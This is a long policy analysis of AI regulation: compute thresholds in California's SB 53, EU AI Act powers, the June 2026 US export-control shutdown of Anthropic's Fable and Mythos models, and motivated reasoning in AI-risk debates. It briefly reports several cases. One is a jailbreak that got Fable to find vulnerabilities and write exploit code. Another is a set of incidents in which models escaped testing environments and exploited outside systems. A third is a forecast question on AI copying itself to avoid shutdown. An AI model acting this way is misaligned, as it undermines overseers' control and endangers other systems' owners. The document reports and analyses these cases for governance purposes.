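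Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services has discretion to accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule in place of the state's own. The law also does not apply where federal law preempts it.

The law gives the Department of Technology three criteria for a good definition: developers should be able to work out early whether it covers them, the calculation should be simple, and outsiders should be able to check it. Compute does well on the first two, which helps explain why legislators keep using it. None of the three concerns how closely a compute threshold tracks danger, although the department must also consider whether the definition still captures the most advanced models.

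### The bet on 10^26 operations

A fixed compute threshold relies on the most capable models continuing to use more compute. In 2025, lawyers thought the main risk was that the law would come to cover too much. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warned that cheaper computing and continued investment could push more models over the threshold. According to Ethan Mollick, a business professor quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic told him that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was below 10^26 operations and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, but that future models would be "much bigger".

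In December 2026 Jared Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models Anthropic had released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that set performance records. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, which lets a developer get more capability from each operation.

Whether the bet succeeds depends on two growth rates. Call a model's compute multiplied by the efficiency of its training method its "effective compute". If effective compute grows by a factor of k each year and efficiency by a factor of g, the operations a developer needs grow by a factor of

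k/g

Suppose a company's best model uses 5 × 10^25 operations today, and effective compute grows tenfold a year.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Operations after one year | Operations after two years | Does SB 53 cover the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 2.5 × 10^26 | 1.25 × 10^27 | Yes, in both years |
| 5 times | 1 × 10^26 | 2 × 10^26 | Only in the second year |
| 10 times | 5 × 10^25 | 5 × 10^25 | No |
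| 20 times | 2.5 × 10^25 | 1.25 × 10^25 | No |

In every row, the company's best model has 100 times as much effective compute after two years. The law covers that model in the first two rows but not the last two. A legislator would therefore have to forecast both spending and progress in algorithms, and companies keep much of their work on algorithms secret.

SB 53's drafters did foresee that later stages of training could matter, so they counted the computing for reinforcement learning and other later changes as well as the first stage. This was sensible because reinforcement learning can add a great deal of capability, as it did with OpenAI's o3. Kaplan's figure for the Claude models seems to use a similar count. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning. Counting the later stages therefore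 does not bring these models back above the law's threshold.

The law can still produce odd results because it adds later training to the original run. If a company spends 9 × 10^25 operations on a model and later improves it with another 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26 and the law covers the improved version. If the company instead trains a better model from scratch with 9 × 10^25, the law does not cover it.

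SB 53 does not require Anthropic to publish a risk assessment when it releases a Claude model below the threshold of 10^26 training operations, or to report a critical safety incident involving one. It only encourages developers to report such incidents. Anthropic probably remains a frontier developer, since one model above the threshold is enough. Vladimir Nesov, in a comment on backslashN's post, points out that Kaplan's statement is compatible with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10^26 operations. If they did, the law still covers the models most likely to be dangerous.

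The law may not keep covering models as capable as Claude Fable 5.0. Nesov guesses that, with methods developed in 2026, a model of the same ability needs only about a third as many operations. If Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10^26 operations, a company could now build a model of similar ability with 10^26. The law covers only models that use more than this, so the new model would fall just outside it. These figures are one commenter's estimates, but such improvements would eventually have the same effect at almost any rate.

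backslashN draws a wider conclusion. Many plans for an international agreement rely on monitoring the largest computing clusters, and a country could evade them more easily if it needed less computing than expected.

Anthropic discloses more than the law requires. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it allocates its computing power. The legislature noted in SB 53 that the major developers had voluntarily published safety frameworks, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. A company can also stop a voluntary practice when it becomes inconvenient. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk concerns frontier models, so it offers little protection against false assurances about models below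 the frontier threshold.

One remedy would be to define coverage by company. By You's estimates, Anthropic's yearly spending on computing rose from $433 million in 2023 to a rate of nearly $40 billion in late 2026, even though most of its new models stayed under 10^26 operations. A threshold based on that spending would easily have covered Anthropic. Such a threshold would miss a small company that copied an efficient method, so the state would still need a way to identify dangerous models directly.

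### Whether the accounts stayed the same

Newsom's position on model size is the hardest to follow. In 2024 he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. SB 53, which he later signed, has the same compute threshold, reserves most of its duties for companies with large revenues, and also ignores the setting in which people use a model. He could reply that a poorly aimed disclosure law does less damage than a poorly aimed ban. That defence is reasonable, but it depends on how strict each bill was, and his veto message put more weight on which models SB 1047 covered.

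The legislature adopted part of his argument without changing the threshold. In SB 53's findings, it acknowledges that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in the future and that the state may then need more legislation. It thus treats the threshold as temporary. Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* takes a similar view from a free-market perspective. It supports the law's limited scope but calls for California to keep its definition of "frontier" up to date.

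Wiener asked for much less in his 2025 bill, and the veto and the opposition explain this better than a change in his forecast, since he used the same compute threshold in both years. OpenAI's objection in 2024 was about innovation and talent, and a weaker bill could address that objection without anyone changing their view of AI's future. Anthropic went from expecting its models to use much more training compute to reporting that most of its new ones were below the threshold. It published the new figures even though they exposed a weakness in the kind of threshold the law relies on.

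In November 2026, Newsom's office released recommendations under which the state would set baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training and deployment. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) adds that the state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of recursive self-improvement. The office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped testing environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems.

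This fits Newsom's demand in 2024 for evidence before strict rules, and it suggests that evidence can change a politician's position. But much of that evidence came from companies' own disclosures and from attacks that outsiders noticed, not from the incident reports that SB 53 had made mandatory. The recommendations would also bring back stronger versions of two requirements in SB 1047, the bill he had vetoed: outside checks and a way to shut models down.

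## Delegated powers in the EU AI Act and executive action in Washington

California's legislature kept the power to update SB 53. The European Union and the US government gave their officials more room to act when AI surprises them. The EU wrote those powers into its AI Act in advance, while the Trump administration improvised in June 2026 by applying an export-control law to two of Anthropic's models.

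Both governments faced the Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits depend on it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge recommended making decisions that people can easily correct when they turn out to be wrong, rather than relying on better forecasts, which he did not expect to solve the dilemma.

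European legislators faced this dilemma while writing the AI Act. When the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed the law in April 2021, the draft had no specific rules for general-purpose models. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, during the negotiations, and the legislators had to add a chapter on such models before the law took effect in August 2024.

### What the Commission can change

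The AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A risk is systemic if it comes from the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant effect on the EU's market, public safety or rights, and can spread through the many products built on a model. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The threshold in California's SB 53 is ten times higher, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations would fall under the EU's presumption but outside SB 53.

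A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer can argue that the model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer must test the model, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

| Commission's power | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Delegated act on thresholds | Raising or lowering the 10^25 figure, or adding other measures | Parliament or the Council can block it |
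| Designation of one model | Applying the extra duties to a model below the threshold | The Commission must consider listed criteria, such as the model's abilities, autonomy and number of users |
| Delegated act on high-risk uses | Adding uses of AI in areas the law already lists, such as hiring | The new use must be at least as risky as the existing ones |

The European Commission can use a delegated act to change the less essential parts of a law. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, have three months to object, and either can extend this to six. Either can also revoke the Commission's power, which runs for five years from August 2024 and renews automatically unless one of them opposes it. The Commission cannot use a delegated act to ban a further AI practice, because that requires a new law.

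The first power, changing the threshold, suits a predictable account of AI risk. The Act gives "algorithmic improvements or increased hardware efficiency" as example reasons for a change. Both are trends, so the legislators expected the number to go out of date and were unsure only when. The second power, designation, is for surprises, such as a small model that turns out to be dangerous. It therefore addresses Newsom's objection to SB 1047 that a law based on size would miss such models.

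Designating a single model may also be faster, because it doesn't involve the three months that Parliament and the Council have to object to a delegated act. If the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, as Anthropic reported in June 2026, it grows 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six. The Commission can start the designation process itself or respond to an alert from a panel of independent scientists, and a developer can ask it to reconsider after six months. But the Commission can amend the criteria for designation by delegated act, so it has some influence over the standard it must apply.

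### The Code of Practice and the digital omnibus

The Act leaves much of the detail to a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. Companies can follow the Code to show that they comply with the law. The version published in July 2025 directs the largest developers to look for other risks in addition to examining four listed dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The list covers the foreseeable risks and the search covers some of the rest, though companies have an incentive not to search their own products thoroughly.

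Most leading Western developers signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Meta refused, complaining of legal uncertainty, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the Act apply to every company it covers.

The Commission relied on guidance in its first year of supervising these models. Its July 2025 guidelines explained which models the law covers and did not change the 10^25 presumption. Only in August 2026 did the Commission gain the power to fine the models' developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

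The rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed were late. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that would start these rules once it had confirmed that standards or similar help were available. Even without that confirmation, the rules would apply by December 2027 to uses such as hiring and by August 2028 to AI inside regulated products. The Commission needed an ordinary law to change the dates because its delegated powers did not cover them. The proposal did not change the 10^25 presumption.

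### The shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The Trump administration began by removing federal AI rules, revoking several of Joe Biden's directives in January 2025, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. On 2 June 2026 the president took a cautious step toward oversight, with an order under which developers could voluntarily show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed it, Fortune (2026) reported. The order avoided licensing at the insistence of David Sacks, the White House's chief AI adviser, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). Sacks feared "regulatory capture", in which the biggest companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them.

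Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Fable to the public on 9 June and Mythos, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Researchers at Amazon had since found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against cyberattacks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Amodei that the requirement would last "until further notice", according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

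The two sides disagree about how serious the bypass was. Officials told FOX Business that it had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives a much milder account, in which the researchers got Fable to identify some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that several weaker models could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration.

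Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but it named the models, so others with access to the report could repeat the test. The government published no evaluation of its own. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts sided with the company in an open letter. The government's worry was still partly reasonable, because Anthropic considered Mythos too dangerous for general release, and a bypass found within three days suggests that people might find worse ones.

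When Anthropic launched Fable, it warned that people would probably eventually find a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous behaviour. Officials and the company had therefore foreseen this kind of bypass, or could have, but had not agreed what to do about it. Anthropic later admitted that governments had "no agreed-upon standard for when to act".

### How officials described the danger

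An unnamed official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own security, which might take a few weeks. Lutnick gave a different reason in his letter. He feared that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report published in Dawn. Another official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. A source close to the company told FOX Business that the first call had contained no details, only a request to take Fable down within 90 minutes.

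These accounts can all be true, but each implies that the restrictions should have ended at a different point. If the government needed time to protect its systems, the restrictions should have ended once it had protected them. If the danger was foreign intelligence services, the restrictions should have lasted as long as those services could gain something from Fable that they could not get elsewhere. If the problem was Anthropic's attitude, the restrictions should have ended when the company cooperated.

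The outcome fits the third account best. On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos to an approved group of more than 100 American companies and agencies. *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (Axios, 2026) reports that he noted "significant progress" but reserved the right to change the restrictions. He lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (2026), Anthropic agreed in exchange to look for security risks, help develop standards for future models and report malicious activity. It also trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but refuses harmless requests more often.

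This was more a settlement than a reversal, since the government kept the power it had used. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* described the June letter as the start of a regime in which the government controls the release of frontier models. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that officials also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

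### The Accord on Super Intelligence

At the end of September the White House returned to voluntary measures. President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord that provides for internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord is not legally binding, though Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said at the event that the public needed to be confident that the technology works as intended.

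The president also issued an order to rename AI "super intelligence" across federal agencies, according to The News International's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives, formally introduces 'super intelligence'* (2026). Using the term for all AI, instead of only for systems that far surpass people, makes it harder to say which systems need strict rules.

The accord was less voluntary than it looked. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". S&P Global (2026) reports that he was talking about companies that ignored the June order, but the bureau still had those tools when the six companies signed the accord in September. A company that expects trouble if it refuses to sign may make promises it would not have offered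 freely.

### Kolt's five principles

*Algorithmic Black Swans*, a Washington University Law Review article by the legal scholar Noam Kolt, proposes how governments could prepare for surprises before they need emergency powers. Kolt argues that AI companies will not prevent large-scale harms on their own, because they compete to build the most capable systems and do not pay for damage spread across society. He found that regulatory proposals in the United States and Europe focused on immediate harms and left gaps for general-purpose models, malicious use and damage to institutions. The final AI Act fills part of the gap for general-purpose models.

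Kolt calls his remedy "algorithmic preparedness" and gives it five principles:

1. Anticipation: regulators should make preventing large-scale harm an explicit goal.
2. Diversification: they should use several strategies that are unlikely to fail for the same reason.
3. Scalability: the strategies should be able to expand as AI spreads and becomes more powerful.
4. Experimentation: regulators should keep trying new strategies and evaluating the results.
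5. Recalibrating risk: when they weigh costs against benefits, they should give more weight to the worst outcomes.

Kolt's proposal to anticipate black swans makes most sense for dangers that people can foresee as a type but not in detail. Taleb defines a black swan as an event that nothing in the past points to, so anticipating one sounds contradictory. Kolt's examples are looser than that definition. They include the COVID-19 pandemic, although health experts had warned of pandemics for years.

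The second principle is the most useful of the five, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose three safeguards each fail 20% of the time. If the failures are independent, all three fail together with a probability of

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8%

If three safeguards each fail 20% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.8% of the time. If one common cause disables all three 5% of the time, and each still fails 20% of the time overall, that figure rises to about 5.4%. The EU's evaluations, incident reports and Code of Practice all depend heavily on what developers tell officials, so a company that misjudged its own model could cause all three to fail at once. Inspectors with their own access to models would reduce this shared dependence.

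The fifth principle gives officials the most discretion. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing $500 billion of damage. Its expected benefit is $0.5 billion, so it fails an ordinary cost-benefit test. If officials give catastrophic losses triple weight, the benefit becomes $1.5 billion and the rule passes. Some extra weight may be right, but an official who chooses it after seeing the rule can justify almost any rule. Officials would need to publish the weight before seeing the rule.

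Hugo Paz, an Argentine researcher, goes further toward experimentation and wants regulators to simulate new rules and revise them repeatedly. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025) argues that fixed risk categories fail because companies redesign products to avoid them, which moves the harm elsewhere. The paper bases this claim on the general theory of complex systems and does not test it on particular AI rules. The claim also raises a problem for Paz's own proposal, because if companies adapt to every rule in unexpected ways, each revision brings surprises too.

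### Dark speculation

Officials preparing for unprecedented events need a way to imagine them without letting fear lead to bad policy. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) proposes using one team to invent detailed catastrophes and another, working like insurance underwriters, to estimate how likely each one is and what it would cost. Decision-makers then combine the results, and the process starts again.

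American terrorism insurance already works a little like this. In 2024 the government asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. The scenario specified the street corner, the amount of explosive, and the speed and direction of the wind. Nothing like it had happened, but insurers could use these details to look up which insured buildings and workers were in the area.

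Carpenter and colleagues divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. Speculation moves events from the third group to the second. Their mathematical model adds up losses from events that arrive at random. In its simplest form, the expected loss per year is

the sum, over all types of event, of (events per year) × (average loss per event)

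Suppose familiar AI accidents happen twice a year and cost $1 billion each. An analyst who looks only at the past would estimate losses of $2 billion a year. If the scenario team describes a disaster that would cost $500 billion, and the underwriters give it a 1% chance each year, the estimate rises to $7 billion. A decade without a disaster would be little evidence for the lower figure, as with Taleb's yearly risks of ruin.

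The separation is meant to limit both complacency and panic. People who have written a vivid story tend to find it plausible and may not want to admit that it would almost never happen. Underwriters are not attached to the story, and its detail helps them notice unlikely steps.

The method still depends on a number that hardly anyone can check. If the underwriters had chosen 0.1% instead of 1%, the total would have been $2.5 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to estimates of extinction risk applies here, because no record of past disasters can show which underwriter is right. Carpenter and colleagues accept that the method cannot remove this deep uncertainty. The method is probably most useful for comparing scenarios and deciding in advance how to respond to each.

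For example, it would have been easy to write a scenario that covered the Fable bypass, such as "Someone finds a narrow jailbreak in the first week", and underwriters would probably have rated it very likely and not very costly. After the shutdown, Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners began to draft a similar scale. It would score a jailbreak by how much ability it adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily others could find it. If this scale had existed on 12 June, the two sides would at least have known which facts they disagreed about.

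### The case against discretion

Broad powers make it hard for companies to know what the law requires and to plan for it. On 18 June two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick 12 questions in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo. They asked which facts had justified the order, whether other models had the same abilities, and what Anthropic had to do to get the restrictions lifted. It was also unclear whether the law applied at all. Experts told Reuters that export rules do not control remote access, which is how customers use AI models, and one said the department had never used this power before.

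The EU's threshold is much clearer, and its designation criteria are at least public. But clear rules are easier to avoid, as Paz warns.

Sacks was right to worry about capture, but discretion does not prevent it. Nolan (2026) reports in *The week that changed AI* that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off the crackdown. Kessler would not confirm the call and insisted that the order "wasn't based on a phone call". Amazon invests in Anthropic but also sells its own AI models, so its motives are unclear. It may simply have reported a security problem, but when one official can act on private information, outsiders cannot tell a responsible warning from an attack on a rival. The jailbreak scale is also open to capture, since some of the largest AI companies are writing it.

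The administration's history with Anthropic suggests that it may also have used its power politically. Earlier in the year the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk" after it refused to let the military use its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the result of the June talks as an uneasy truce. The Next Web (2026) reports that people close to the talks told Bloomberg it helped when Amodei took a hands-off role. A company's access to the market should not depend on who represents it. But officials also pressured OpenAI, which had no comparable quarrel with them, and this counts against the idea that the order was only revenge.

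Accountability was weakest of all. Kessler told Congress that the letter had not gone through the multi-department review that ordinary licence applications get, because that review was not required. Representative Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that private letters to single companies were replacing open rules that apply to everyone. Anthropic had made a similar point in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

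| | EU change to the threshold | EU designation of a model | US letter of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commission | Commission | Commerce Secretary |
| Grounds | The threshold no longer reflects the state of the art | Public criteria | A feared use by foreign military intelligence |
| Who can stop it first | Parliament or the Council | Nobody | Nobody |
| Review | Either can revoke the power | The developer can ask again after six months | None promised |
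| End | When the Commission or the legislature changes it | When the Commission accepts that the risk has gone | "Until further notice" |

### Judgment or a search for power

An official who says that AI is unpredictable may believe it but may also want more power, since unpredictability is an argument for giving officials discretion. The Commission's proposal to delay its own rules for high-risk uses is some evidence of restraint, because an institution interested only in control would be unlikely to propose that. But the same proposal would also have given the Commission's AI Office a larger role in supervising some AI systems.

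Officials in Washington named a particular danger and acted within days of learning about it, mostly without claiming that AI was unpredictable. Speed was an advantage of the June letter, and lifting it after 18 days was the sort of easy correction that Collingridge recommended. Kessler later testified that he expected more rules on frontier models, but when a Republican questioned the bureau's priorities, he answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He was defending a power that he did not want to tie to many written conditions.

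Nobody can list every emergency in advance, so unpredictability can justify broad grounds for starting an emergency measure. But it is no reason to omit the conditions for ending the measure, because by the time officials act, they know what alarmed them and can write down what would reassure them. If they refuse, they are more likely to be protecting their bargaining position than responding to uncertainty.

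A sunset clause ends a measure on a fixed date unless someone renews it, so the burden falls on the officials who want to continue it. If the June letter had been set to lapse after 30 days unless the department published its evidence, the shutdown would have been no shorter, but Anthropic could have negotiated without fearing that it might last indefinitely. The EU's five-year limit is weaker than it looks, because the power continues if Parliament and the Council do nothing. If the power instead expired unless both voted to keep it, they would have to examine how the Commission had used it.

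Triggers, which put a measure into effect when a stated condition is met, give officials less discretion but require some foresight. They suit trends, such as rising compute, and dangers that people can already describe, such as a severe jailbreak. A final deadline can keep a trigger from delaying a measure indefinitely. Under the digital omnibus, for example, the Commission would decide when standards were ready, but the final deadlines would apply whatever it decided.

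No trigger exists for real surprises, so oversight must rely more on review. A reviewer needs the evidence, independence from the official who acted, and the authority to end the measure. The four House members were independent but had neither the evidence nor the authority, and both models were back online by the time Kessler testified.

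## Tests for telling an honest framing from a motivated one

Officials, companies and campaigners can all gain from particular descriptions of AI risk. People often come to believe what suits them, so someone can repeat a convenient claim in good faith without having weighed the evidence fairly.

### How motivated reasoning works

The standard account of motivated reasoning, psychologist Ziva Kunda's *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), distinguishes two goals people may have when they think about a question. With an accuracy goal, they want the right answer, whatever it is. With a directional goal, they want a particular answer, so they search their memory for facts and rules that support it. They do not notice that the search is one-sided, or that they could have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted to. Kunda also stressed that people reach the conclusion they want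 only if they can build a case that seems reasonable to them.

In one of her experiments, men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was dangerous for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when it described the risks as serious. Men showed no such difference. The comparison with men answers the old objection that heavy users may simply have thought caffeine safe beforehand, because men presumably had similar beliefs about caffeine but the article did not threaten them.

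A 1979 experiment by Lord, Ross and Lepper shows how the bias affects people's judgment of research. They recruited 48 Stanford students, half of whom supported the death penalty and half of whom opposed it, and gave them two invented studies, one finding that it deterred murder and one that it did not. Guess and Coppock (2020) repeated the procedure with 118 people online. Participants in both experiments rated how well the researchers had conducted each study, on a scale from −8 to 8.

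| Participants | Study that found deterrence | Study that found none |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, original | 1.5 | −1.6 |
| Opponents, original | −2.1 | −0.3 |
| Supporters, repeat | 4.0 | 0.8 |
| Opponents, repeat | −0.6 | 2.3 |

Each group preferred the study that agreed with it. The students in the original experiment also reported that the mixed evidence had made their views more extreme. Guess and Coppock doubt this conclusion because every student read the same mixture, which left no comparison group. When they randomly varied how much evidence people saw for each side, supporters and opponents both moved towards the evidence. People can apparently rate an opposing study poorly and still learn from it.

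Researchers disagree more about whether skilled reasoners are the most biased. Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, asked people to interpret a small table of results that was easy to misread. In an example of such a table from *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data*, crime rose in 223 cities with gun control and fell in 75, while it rose in 107 cities without gun control and fell in 21. Crime therefore rose in 75% of the cities with gun control and 84% of those without, so the results favour gun control, but comparing only 223 with 107 makes it look harmful. Kahan and colleagues found that political disagreement about the gun results was greatest among people who were best with numbers.

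Several other teams could not reproduce this. According to *Failure of failure to replicate* (2018), Kahan objected that calling one of these studies a failed replication was misleading because its sample size and mix of participants were different. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, met that objection with a representative sample of 2,355 Americans, twice as many as in the original. Participants were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics, but skill with numbers helped them equally whether or not it did. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning*, a study of 1,114 people, found no political bias in how they read data about the pandemic.

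The bias is moderate and varies by subject. The evidence gives little support to the idea that experts are especially good at fooling themselves, which would have been a reason to distrust AI researchers in particular.

### Self-persuasion and lying

Motivated reasoners differ from liars in that they believe what they say. The clearest evidence that people persuade themselves comes from debating competitions, where the organisers decide at random which side each team will argue. In *Self-Persuasion* (2021), Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele surveyed 473 debaters from 58 countries at four tournaments. After 15 minutes to prepare, and just before speaking, the debaters estimated how likely certain facts were to be true and how likely their side was to win the same debate in other rooms. More accurate answers gave them a better chance of winning money, so they had a reason to report what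 they thought.

Debaters leaned towards the side they had drawn, both on the facts and on the strength of the case. The views of the two sides differed by about a quarter of a standard deviation. If the answers follow a bell curve, a typical debater was more favourable to their own side than about 60% of their opponents were to that same side. Neither an hour of hearing the opposing arguments nor a prize ten times as large removed the gap. The effect was about a fifth as large as in laboratory experiments, but it appeared within 15 minutes.

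This was partly because debaters spent their preparation time finding arguments for their own side and did not correct for this afterwards. Believing their case also helped them, since debaters whose views happened to match their side scored higher. *Persuasion and self persuasion* (2020) reports a similar result from a laboratory experiment. People became more confident that they had done well on an intelligence test when they learned that they could earn money by convincing others of this, and the confidence made them more persuasive.

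A lobbyist or campaigner who argues one side for years could well be swayed by their own arguments more than a student who argues it for an afternoon. An oath or a lie detector would not reveal this bias, because such a person would be saying what they believed.

### Why a convenient framing proves little

Because the organisers of the debating experiment assigned the positions, it could show that a position changes beliefs. In AI policy, people choose their own positions, so their beliefs also influence which position they take. Someone who expects a runaway feedback process has good reason to want AI development slowed, and someone who expects gradual change has good reason to oppose drastic restrictions. Sound reasoning should therefore produce a match between framing and policy.

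People also choose employers and causes that fit what they already believe. Suppose 500 of 1,000 engineers think AI's risks are manageable and 500 do not. If 40% of the first group and 10% of the second take jobs at AI companies, the companies will employ 200 from the first and 50 from the second. Four fifths of these employees will hold the belief that suits their employer, although nobody has changed their mind.

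Field (2025) found a pattern of this kind in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, a survey of 111 AI experts, about two thirds of them academics. The experts rated their agreement with nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
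| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Experts' beliefs also correlated with their policy preferences. Those who wanted to build AGI soon rated the statement about turning AIs off 3.4 on average, while those who never wanted to build it rated it 1.8. Field describes two broad views of AI, as a tool that people control and as an agent that they may not be able to control.

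Field suggests that some experts are sceptical because they do not know the safety literature. Among those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about its dangers, so the difference doesn't show that reading changed anyone's mind. Field also had participants read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or another technology, and their opinions barely changed. This is only weak evidence against his suggestion, since the passage took less than five minutes to read.

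The sample is also limited, because only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and roughly ten of the respondents were safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. Still, more than three quarters of all respondents agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, so the groups disagree less than public arguments suggest.

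### An attempt to resolve the disagreement

If the disagreement came mainly from ignorance of the other side's arguments, long discussion should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* describes a test of this in April and May 2023. Eleven people who worried about AI and eleven sceptics spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and talking together to find out why they disagreed. All the worried participants were experts in the field, and nine of the sceptics were "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant 31.

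| Median forecast | Sceptics | Worried participants |
|---|---|---|
| AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Extinction or other severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The two groups' estimates of AI risk by 2100 hardly converged, although each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both expected AI to outperform people at almost all economically relevant mental work by then. But the sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried participants started from what has happened to less intelligent species when a more intelligent one arrived.

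The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer. One of the best was whether independent testers would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown, but they expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute names motivated reasoning as one possible cause of the disagreement, but its results fit honest differences in starting assumptions equally well. The sample was small, and the worried participants came through the effective altruism movement and Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

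A larger tournament had produced the same stalemate. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that four months of discussion, with rewards for good arguments, did not materially move either side. AI forecasters are not unusually stubborn. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, researchers asked scholars from other adversarial collaborations whether anyone had changed their beliefs, and about 34% said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

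### Six tests

A speaker's conduct can be better evidence of honesty than whether their views are convenient for them. The six tests below check for conduct that would be common among people who weigh the evidence fairly and less common among people who start from a policy. The tests are useful only if people also apply them to their allies. Kahan warned in Discover's *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that people may notice motivated reasoning only in those who disagree with them.

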